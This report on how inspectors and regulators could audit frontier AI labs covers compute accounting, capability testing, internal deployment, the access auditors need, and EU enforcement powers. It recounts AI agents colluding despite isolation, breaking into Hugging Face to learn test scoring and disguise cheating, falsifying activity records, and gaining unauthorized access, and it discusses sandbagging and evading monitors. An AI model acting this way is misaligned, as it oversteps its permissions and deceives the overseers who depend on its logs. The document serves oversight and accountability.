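The inspector should first check the assumed speed. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses a peak of 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second for one widely used chip and assumes that the main stage of training achieves 15% to 35% of it. At those rates, the missing time amounts to only 1.3 to 3.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Faster chips would raise the figure.

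Next the inspector would ask what the lab counts as "declared training." Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs behind released models took about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, and 12% and 23% at two Chinese companies. The rest went to work such as experiments, generating training data, and training models that were never released. If the invented lab's 6 million chip-days cover only final runs, 1 million for all its other research would be surprisingly little. If the 6 million already include experiments, the missing million needs another explanation. There may be an innocent one, such as crashed jobs, time spent debugging, chips waiting for their next task, or small experiments that nobody logged.

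The timing would help tell these apart. A million chip-days could be all 100,000 chips standing idle for ten days, or about 11,000 chips working for all 90 days. Idle hours scattered across the data center suggest waste. If the same 11,000 linked chips were busy for weeks, the inspector would ask who started the job, what files it saved and where those files are now.

Inspectors could use electricity readings to check whether chips were busy without relying on the lab's logs, since idle chips draw less power. The readings may also show what kind of work the chips were doing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the regular rhythm that training produces in a data center's power use. In simulations, their method caught at least 96% of training runs that an operator had falsely declared as service to users but had not otherwise disguised.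 Of the eight disguises they also tried, only one worked well against short observations, and in small-scale training it required about twice as much computing, or more. Inspectors have yet to show that the method works in a real data center with an uncooperative owner.

Inspectors would also need to check the 8 million chip-days that the lab did explain. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a declared job can involve more arithmetic than its result required, and an operator might hide other work in the excess. Inspectors could rerun parts of some declared jobs and see whether the results match. As with nuclear accounts, the method covers only declared sites, a limit that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes in its definition. If the lab had rented chips elsewhere under another name, its accounts could still balance.

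### Tests of dangerous abilities

Since a developer's precautions depend on its test results, an auditor has to check whether those results are right. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, describes several ways to do this in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025).

An auditor can rerun a test to check whether the scoring was faulty, or whether the model does much better when the tester rewords a question slightly. Rerunning matters most for results just below a danger threshold. But rerunning a badly designed test only repeats the mistake. A quiz about viruses may measure textbook microbiology instead of the ability to make a weapon, and a hacking puzzle may have little in common with a real attack. A specialist has to examine the test's design to find such faults. Someone also has to check whether the scores support the company's conclusion, since a sound test of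 one ability may not show that the whole model is safe.

Auditors need to know which version of the model the company tested. A version trained to refuse dangerous requests may score low because it refuses, while testing a version without that training shows what could happen if the safeguards failed. A model may also deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Bad findings would include that the company reported only its most reassuring results or tested a weaker version than the one it released.

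The Frontier Model Forum cautions that rerunning tests takes time and computing power, that models give different answers to the same question, and that copying a test exactly may expose company secrets. It says outside assessments should complement a developer's own. Its members have an interest in keeping audits light, but variation between runs is a real problem. An auditor should repeat a test several times before accusing anyone of misreporting the result.

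### Internal use of unreleased models

Labs can use a model internally for months before releasing it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its release, according to Delaney and colleagues. Anthropic gave staff access to Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, six weeks before announcing it, and at the time did not plan to release it generally because it could find and exploit software flaws.

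*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) focuses most on "privileged tasks," which shape the developer's own research and systems, such as producing training data, evaluating other models and maintaining the infrastructure. A fault in a model doing this work could carry over into its successors, and outsiders are unlikely to notice. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) observes that when a public product goes wrong, people complain and the company often fixes it, but internal use creates no such pressure.

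An inspector would ask for a list of every model in internal use, including versions without safeguards, with what each may do and who can use it. The inspector would also check when each model was reviewed and when staff got access. For example, Anthropic carried out a 24-hour review before it let staff use Mythos Preview. An inspector would confirm that the review ended before access began, which is a question of compliance, and would then assess whether a day was long enough for an adequate review. Bad findings would include staff using a model before anyone had reviewed it, or a model having permission to change the software that monitors it.

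*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) reported that outside checks still largely ignored this kind of use in December 2025. METR then ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave it access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment," a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it robust against serious efforts to find and stop it. METR expected the agents' limited ability to resist such efforts to change substantially within months, so that part of the conclusion is probably out of date.

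The pilot focused on companies instead of product launches, which METR (2026) considers a much more promising way to assess the risk that models act against their developers' wishes. But any company could have withdrawn without the public finding out. METR also admits that, partly to preserve its working relationships, it left out some unflattering remarks, which it considered poorly supported or irrelevant.

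### Logs of what AI agents did

AI agents write and run code, start experiments and change files, often faster than anyone can watch. An inspector would examine action logs, alerts from monitoring software and the staff's responses to find out whether agents had done anything without authorization and whether the company had noticed.

Delaney and colleagues organize the question around means, opportunity and motive. A developer can argue that its agents lack the ability to do serious harm, but this argument weakens with each new model. It can argue that permissions and monitoring leave them no opportunity, which is convincing only if someone regularly tries to get past the controls. Or it can argue that the agents have no inclination to cause harm. Developers test this by giving a model what looks like a chance to misbehave unobserved, but the result is weaker evidence if the model recognizes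 the test.

Delaney and colleagues want companies to report even minor oddities, such as an agent trying to obtain resources it doesn't need. An inspector could draw a random sample of agent sessions, have experts read them, and compare what they find with what the company's monitors flagged. Gaps in the logs, alerts that nobody opened and agents that could edit their own records would all be bad findings.

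Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors read it for signs of trouble. This works less well if training has led a model to leave those signs out. Delaney and colleagues report that Anthropic accidentally trained against its models' written reasoning in at least two incidents, and that the company said it was uncertain how much one of them had affected Mythos Preview. An inspector therefore has to check how the company trained a model before treating a log with no signs of trouble as reassuring.

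### Disclosure on automated AI research

Developers use many of these agents to build better AI. If the agents speed up that research enough, a regulator that updates its rules once a year could fall far behind. In August 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed that developers report regularly to the US government on how much of their research is done by AI.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes a reporting requirement that borrows from the reports companies file for investors. Developers would file every quarter, and again within four business days of discovering a material change. The requirement would apply to companies that have started training a model with at least 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

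The main figures would be ones an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power that goes to work AI systems do on their own. Companies could add their own estimates, for instance of how many researchers the AI is equivalent to, but only as a supplement. They would also report what share of the AI's output a person had examined, and whether human oversight was meaningful. ARI would judge this by asking:

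- whether people can and do step in before the company uses the AI's work
- whether the work arrives slowly enough for a supervisor to assess it properly
- whether the supervisor has the information and resources to check that the system is safe
- whether the review process gives people real control over the AI's decisions

Most of each filing would stay confidential. Companies would publish summaries of the part on safety and oversight, and the government would publish combined figures for the industry once a year. Companies would face penalties for knowingly false statements, but not for truthful ones, however alarming.

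California and New York already require developers to summarize the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. ARI's plan would add common measurements, so officials could compare companies and track trends. It would also produce evidence on whether AI that improves AI leads to runaway progress or soon stalls, which experts dispute.

The proposed figures measure activity better than progress. A lab could devote half its computers to AI-designed experiments and learn very little, while another made a breakthrough with a few. Delaney and colleagues suggest some more direct measures of progress, including how much less computing a developer needs each year to reach the same performance. Review rates can also mislead, because a tired engineer who approves everything still counts as a human reviewer. An inspector could check how often reviewers reject work, or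 plant an error and see whether anyone catches it.

### Protection of the weights

An inspector would check who could copy the model weights and whether the company would notice. Delaney and colleagues propose that developers report how many people have each level of access, how they vet those people and what security violations have occurred. The list of those with access should include AI agents. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, developers should guard against disloyal staff and models that copy themselves out of the company.

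An inspector could compare the access list with the payroll and ask for the location of every copy, including any in a customer's data center. Finding a former employee with a working account or a copy missing from the inventory would be bad. The company could also stage a mock theft to time its security team's response. Brundage and colleagues know of at least two frontier companies that have had AI research secrets stolen, and they expect there are more.

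Delaney and colleagues recommend giving regulators this material in a separate confidential document, so the public would see little more than the auditor's conclusion.

### Incident reports

The FRONTIER Act defines four kinds of critical safety incident: unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control of a model; and a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred, while California allows 15 days. Both set a 24-hour limit when someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

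To find unreported incidents, an inspector would search the company's repair tickets, security alerts and internal messages for events that fit the definition, then check whether each was reported. One missing report might be a mistake, but several about the same model would suggest that someone chose not to file them.

Companies will have to interpret the definition, and some will interpret it in their own favor, as Texas A&M did with Q fever exposures. The bill doesn't define "loss of control," so it is arguable whether the OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face would count. Inspectors should therefore also read the cases a company considered and decided not to report.

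### Decisions to train and release

A safety framework is of little use if nobody can delay a launch to enforce it. Inspectors would therefore ask who decided to train or release a model, what they knew at the time and who could have stopped them.

Inspectors would examine board minutes and organization charts to see who has formal authority, and approval emails, release checklists and records of disputes to see how people used it. Homewood and colleagues also suggest a walkthrough, in which the reviewer follows one process from start to finish and notes who did each step. Bad findings would include an approval dated after the release, or an exception that nobody justified in writing. If the person responsible for safety has never delayed anything, the inspector should look at the decisions that came closest to a delay, to help judge whether no model needed delaying or the person lacked the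 power to delay one.

The FRONTIER Act would have auditors assess whether a company has appointed senior people to carry out its framework and given them real authority. The framework would have to explain how the company decides whether to release a model or use it internally. The bill doesn't list the decision to start or continue a training run, although a model could become dangerous during training. ARI would require frameworks to state the conditions for stopping development as well as release.

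### Staff interviews and protection for people who report problems

Interviews can show whether people follow the procedures in the documents. An inspector might ask an engineer to describe the last time a test gave a worrying result, then compare the answer with the official account. If several people describe a process that differs from the written one, the document is probably inaccurate.

Homewood and colleagues warn that people who know an auditor will read their messages may write less, or move sensitive conversations to places that leave no record. But they also cite research suggesting that employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management. Whether employees do so at an AI lab will depend on what they expect to happen to them afterward. An inspector should find out how staff can report a concern outside their own chain of command, how many have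 done so, and what happened to those who did.

Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers and, at the highest of their four levels of assurance, rewards for people who reveal hidden computing or theft. Under ARI's plan, a whistleblower's disclosure could prompt a special examination. Rewards may attract false or trivial claims, so inspectors would have to check each one against the logs. They would also need to speak with junior staff without managers present, since senior people may keep quiet, as they did at Texas A&M.

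## How much access does an auditor need?

An auditor can compare a company's records only if the company hands them over. AI companies resist giving outsiders deep access because it can expose trade secrets, users' private data and the model itself. Auditors want more access, and the two sides have mostly argued about how far into the model an outsider should see. An auditor's findings also depend on the auditor's time and computing power, and on who chooses the evidence.

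### From answers to company records

With black-box access, the most limited kind, the auditor sends the model questions and reads its answers, much as any customer can. This is enough to learn whether a model will explain how to make a toxin when asked. Brundage and colleagues would also give auditors a generous limit on the number of questions and, for some claims, a version of the model without its safeguards.

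At the next level of access, the auditor also sees the probabilities behind each answer. A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word and then picking one. If an auditor asks a model whether it would disable its own monitoring and it answers "no," the model may have given that word a probability of 99% or 51%. An auditor who sees only the answer can't tell which, and so wouldn't know if the model had nearly said something else.

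An auditor with deeper access can also examine the model's internal activity. A model passes text through layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. These numbers can contain information that doesn't appear in the answer, including signs that the model is lying, and researchers can train a small program to detect it. An auditor who can alter the model can also train it further, for example to remove its refusals and find out what a thief could do with it. Full access to the weights and internal activity is called white-box access, and anything between that and black-box access is called gray-box access.

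Training data can show what the company taught the model and whether the training examples included the test questions. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* cites an exercise in which researchers had to find a model's hidden objective. A team with the weights and training data found it, while a team that could only question the model did not.

An auditor can learn what a company did from its records and staff. When METR (2025) reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, it read the unredacted draft and obtained further unpublished evidence from the company in writing and in conversation. Such evidence also matters because an auditor can't rely on tests alone. A model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested.

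Auditors can take these steps in any order. One auditor might interview the whole safety team without seeing any of the model's internal activity, while another might have the weights without knowing who approved the release.

Every level of access carries some risk for the company. Even with ordinary customer access, outsiders have worked out details of a model's design and extracted text from its training data. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, and that only some members of the audit team see the most sensitive material. Companies do something similar before a merger, when a "clean team" studies confidential files without taking part in business decisions. The auditor also needs to keep its test questions secret, since a company that sees them could train its model to pass. If a company refuses access without a good reason,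 Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Readers can easily misread an audit report if they don't know how much the auditor saw. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can give. The levels do not rate the company, so an auditor could conclude with very high assurance that its safeguards are poor.

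| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor might conclude | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, its probabilities and written reasoning, and a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
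| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some internal activity, samples of training data and logs, computing records, past incidents, and staff in several departments | The company's test results hold up when repeated, and it followed its release procedure for this model | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data, any decision, and all relevant staff | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring equipment; tampered hardware |
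| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records and unannounced visits | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The levels differ mainly in whether the audit guards against fraud as well as error. At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and can catch sloppy work or selectively reported test results, but still assumes the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. At AAL-3 and AAL-4, the auditor no longer makes that assumption. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 might be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat if it could.

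They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they judged that the top two levels were not yet feasible. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

One obstacle is proving that nothing is missing. An auditor can check every document the company provides and still not know about a model the company left out. An auditor could also miss a small action with large consequences, such as an employee carrying the weights out of a data center on a USB stick. Computing records can help auditors find some of what they would otherwise miss, but auditors can't yet rely on these records to find everything.

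Audit findings also go out of date quickly, so auditors would need to monitor labs continuously. They could perhaps use a resident inspector, or a device that sends a small, agreed stream of data out of the data center and lets no data in.

The evidence that would reassure an outsider is often hard to separate from the company's secrets. Zero-knowledge proofs, which mathematically prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, might eventually solve this problem, but they take too much computation to use on frontier models. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have helped test another approach, in which protected hardware lets an evaluator test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. So far this has worked only with small models that are not in commercial use.

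These are technical barriers to AAL-4, but much of AAL-3 depends on the company's permission. A company could let an auditor interview anyone and examine any decision without waiting for new cryptography, and Brundage and colleagues suggest starting trials with existing procedures.

### Can more questions or computing power replace access?

Auditors at higher assurance levels get more access, time and money together, so the scale can't show which of these matters most. Salil Goyal, Sarah Cen and Daniel Ho tried to separate the effects of some of them in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026).

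For each of three tasks, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to act as the auditor. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could see, how many queries it had to work with, and how large it was. The probe's size, measured by its number of adjustable parameters, stood in for the auditor's computing power. They ran each combination 64 times with different random starting conditions.

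| Audit task | Models audited | Queries | Parameters in the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure a bias between two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Spot a falsified response | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect a lie | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 per model | 1,200 to 30,000 |

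A classifier sorts cases into categories, as a bank's software might sort loan applicants into those likely and unlikely to repay. In the first task, the probe had to estimate the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups:

gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|

If the averages are 0.60 and 0.45, the gap is 0.15. More queries reduced the average error in estimating this gap by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Access to the classifier's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which is unsurprising because the gap is defined by the classifier's outputs, and the probe already included those.

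The second task simulated a dishonest developer who sometimes answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input, chosen so that the response would look plausible but reverse the model's actual answer. Goyal, Cen and Ho scored the probe by how likely it was to rate a randomly chosen falsified response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

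Probes given only the classifier's final answer scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or number of queries. On average, access to the raw score behind the answer added 0.08, access to the layer nearest the output added 0.06, and access to the layer nearest the input added 0.05. Access to the middle layer added almost nothing. Together, these gains raised the average to only about 0.69, though that average includes probes with very few queries. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data made little difference. The layer nearest the input probably helped because it still held traces of the input that the classifier had actually processed.

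In the third task, the probe classified language models' replies as lies or not. The replies came from a public collection in which some models were told to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. Access to the layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, while each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 examples, making the probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035.

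More examples usually made up for only some of the missing access. The average score was 0.90 with 3,000 examples and no access to the layers, 0.92 with only 100 examples and one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 examples and one layer. Probes that used only the text of the reply scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on a model from the French company Mistral. The Mistral model was also the only one for which extra examples could fully make up for the lack of access to its layers.

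Asking more questions can therefore replace access most easily when the outputs already contain what the auditor wants to measure, as they do with bias. It is no substitute for access when the company may be falsifying the answers, because the additional answers would be just as doubtful. A law that set one level of access for every audit could require sensitive material that some audits don't need and still give others too little. Goyal, Cen and Ho suggest that rules specify the access, data and computing power for each audit purpose.

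The most worrying result for auditors is that the probes were much worse at detecting unfamiliar lies. Probes with the most data and full access scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on, but averaged 0.67 on other kinds. In one test, models lied under pressure by choosing a different answer from the one they gave in neutral conditions. The probe for Meta's Llama model scored 0.49 on these lies, which is no better than guessing. When probes could see the models' layers, extra training examples usually made them slightly worse at detecting new kinds of lies, perhaps because they learned quirks of the familiar kind. An auditor can't know in advance how a new model might deceive, so a high score on known lies is weak evidence that a detector will work.

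The finding that different tasks need different resources is more trustworthy than any particular score, because the exact numbers may not carry over to real audits. The classifiers in the first two tasks took only five inputs each, and all the probes learned from examples that researchers had already labeled, which an auditor examining an unreleased model would rarely have. A human auditor can also base each question on the last answer, or ask an engineer to explain an odd result. Better methods might achieve more with the same resources, so Goyal, Cen and Ho treat their results as a minimum. But their charts of the trade-offs show the best of 64 runs on the test data, which makes the probes look better than they would in a typical run.

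### The outside investigation at OpenAI

The experiment did not vary how long the auditor had or who selected the evidence, and both mattered in a real case. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during an OpenAI cybersecurity test. OpenAI did not realize its own agents were responsible until about a week later, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

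OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the terms in unusual detail. OpenAI invited them to its offices for two days, then asked them back twice, for a total of six days between July 29 and August 16. They agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what the agents did and why, and whether the agents hid their actions. OpenAI added the last question, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the behavior.

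The researchers took no payment, but they used about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. They could publish the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other unpublished information. It also limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' written reasoning, although their private report to the company had more than 100.

The investigators could not query the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and closed it to its own researchers too. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant the investigators could read what the agents had done but not test what they would do in slightly different circumstances. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They had to ask for data, which OpenAI supplied on several occasions, and they spoke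 with nine of its researchers.

Despite these limits, Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so they could make their cheating look legitimate. News reports had described the attack as an attempt to steal the test answers, but the agents had already worked out how to produce them.

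They also found that, of the roughly 1,300 activity records they reviewed, agents had falsified parts of at least 96, or about 7%. The cases they found were small, obvious experiments, but the reviewers could not rule out subtler ones.

If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, its findings would have been considerably poorer, and readers might not have known it. For the first two visits, the researchers had about 285 records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After the researchers pointed out that this left gaps, OpenAI provided a much larger set on the third visit. The researchers checked its coverage by picking 100 messages at random and trying to find the agent that had written each one, and concluded that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity from the main week. Cotra said in *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were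 kept on a short leash*, a New York Times report reprinted by The Indian Express, that the team's view of the incident had changed "in big ways" over the six days. The team learned how the agents had organized themselves only on the last day.

Computing power partly made up for the lack of time. OpenAI raised the limit on how much text the investigators' AI tools could process tenfold. Many of the records were too long for the investigators to read themselves, so they had AI agents analyze them. The agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, which was also too much to check fully. Some of the agents' errors went unnoticed for some time, and Wijk described the agents as "very credulous" about the explanations they read in the records. The investigators mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident, and they could not rule out that it had misled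 them.

The published estimates of audit costs are also rough. The $400,000 in computing credits alone falls within the range that Brundage and colleagues gave for an entire AAL-1 audit, and it paid for analyzing roughly one week of activity.

### What the investigators could not examine

OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13, and nearly all the data came from the last week of that period. The investigators therefore could not examine how agents began communicating without permission in May or how they kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems after July 13. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, or the company's own investigation and planned repairs.

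Soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack, METR had urged companies to log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder. METR wanted these investigations to determine whether an incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents might have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior. The agreement with OpenAI covered none of these questions, so the investigators could describe what the agents had done but had little basis for saying whether it would happen again.

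Some of the sharpest criticism came from a colleague, Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, who told the New York Times that the investigation had covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. He thought the break-in at OpenAI itself probably mattered more for judging how serious the incident was and whether the company was fixing the problem. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, pointed out that outsiders examine nuclear and aircraft systems even though the makers of those systems also have intellectual property to protect.

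Other critics objected to the investigation's voluntary basis as well as its scope. Two experts quoted in Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, contrasted the case with a plane crash, after which government investigators arrive with legal authority to compel evidence. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the OpenAI incident had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent."

The investigators were more positive. They said OpenAI's staff had been forthcoming, and called the exercise "an excellent precedent" for independent investigations. But they also disclosed that they had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. Investigators with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about whether companies will invite them.

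The complaint about scope is stronger than the one about redaction. The investigators stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, and readers can weigh that assurance. For the weeks that the agreement left out, readers have only OpenAI's own report, which the three researchers did not see before publication and had no mandate to check.

### The promise of employee-like access

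The embedded assessments that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised should allow deeper access. Anthropic says its evaluators will be able to observe training, speak with staff and study how it builds and uses its models. The company acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for such access or for what evaluators may report, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

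In November 2026, OpenAI announced assessments by the research organizations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that the terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the article's criticism rests largely on terms that OpenAI and the assessors published. Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, far longer than the Hugging Face investigators had, but OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo can interview and may withhold information to protect security or intellectual property. Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves in advance. Goodfire says it will have "deep access" to internal models and systems but does not define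 the phrase.

METR said in October that independent experimenters would ideally have the same access to a company's code and computing systems, including training code, as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Because each group will work under different terms, a clean result from one may mean much less than one from another.

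## What may governments inspect today, and what limits them?

METR and Apollo work inside OpenAI on terms the company accepted. Few governments have the legal power to examine an AI developer without its agreement. The EU can compel a developer to hand over documents and give access to a model. Illinois requires large developers to hire an outside auditor. The US federal government mostly tests models by agreement. If it sent inspectors to a lab without warning, the company could probably turn them away until a judge approved the visit.

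### Documents and model access in the EU

The EU's 2024 AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, wherever they are based. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers to health, safety or society. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to investigate and punish violations through its AI Office, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

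Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers of increasing severity. Article 91 of the Act lets officials demand documents, such as technical records and summaries of training data. Article 92 lets them test the model themselves or appoint experts to do it. Article 93 lets them order the company to fix a problem, restrict the model's availability in the EU or withdraw it.

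The EU's AI Office needs a reason to test a model. Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it can run tests if documents from the company leave the company's compliance in doubt, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. It must first consult a board of national representatives.

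Article 92 mentions source code but not model weights. In July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set out in more detail what officials may request, which can include the weights, the machines that run the model, and the ability to change the model's internal state while using it. Officials can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have. They can also make the company switch off logging of what they do, which helps keep their test questions secret.

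This is far more than OpenAI gave the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, who could not question the main model. But the access has to suit the evaluation's purpose. Officials who only wanted to know whether a chatbot explains how to make a toxin might struggle to justify a request for its weights.

The outside experts must be independent of the developer. Before appointing one, the Commission checks for shared owners, managers or staff, and for contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. The company can object to an expert, but the Commission decides. Few people are qualified to test frontier models, and many of them already work with the labs, so this rule may exclude some of the best candidates.

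The Commission can fine a company that ignores a request, refuses access or gives misleading answers. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. In an emergency, if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a violation, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

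### Entering a company's offices

None of these powers over models includes a right to enter the developer's offices. An amendment to the Act did give the Commission a right of entry, but it covers AI products, not models. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, and the new powers became available on August 2, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology laws.

*Article 75a*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets officials enter a company's premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms during the inspection. If the company resists, national authorities must help the officials, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's approval, the judge checks that the planned measures are not arbitrary or excessive but may not question whether the inspection is needed.

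This applies mainly to products that a developer builds on its own model, and to AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The amendment excludes some products, including those used in law enforcement and the courts, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

| What officials may do | General-purpose model, such as GPT-6 | Product built on it, such as ChatGPT |
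|---|---|---|
| Demand documents | Yes | Yes |
| Get technical access | Yes, including the weights if the purpose justifies it | Yes |
| Enter offices | No | Yes, within the EU |

A lab's models and products share staff and records, so an inspection of ChatGPT could turn up evidence about the model it runs on. Article 75a allows the Commission to use that evidence for any purpose under the AI Act. But officials must state the subject of the inspection when they arrive, and a company could ask the EU's Court of Justice to strike down an inspection that was only a pretext for examining a model.

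Geography is a bigger limit. OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco, and Google DeepMind in London. EU officials could search a Dublin office, but most of the researchers and computers they would want to see are outside the EU.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq dates them to August 29, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported them on August 26. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) gives August 24, which is more likely to be right because Mätzler's firm represents AI companies in the EU.

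The AI Office sent questions about transparency and copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. It sent a second set, on safety and security, to developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, later said the second set covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

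In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The inquiry concerned the break-in at Hugging Face and a separate case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three organizations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. A legal power, unlike an invitation, lets officials demand more when they find a company's account incomplete. The reports describe questions but no findings, and the Commission has not said what the answers contained.

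In guidance for companies, the European Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" for checking compliance. These discussions may get results faster than a formal case, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether officials are resolving problems or overlooking them.

Regulators with a legal right to a model may also have to wait for it. According to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos because of US export control orders, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. Some of that wait came before August. Until then, regulators depended on companies volunteering access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. A fine can pressure a company that refuses, but it is less useful when the company's own government forbids it to comply.

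### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

The AI Act regulates products, and many of its duties begin when a company puts one on the market. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened before that point, during tests. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Office can investigate them, because the Act exempts research.

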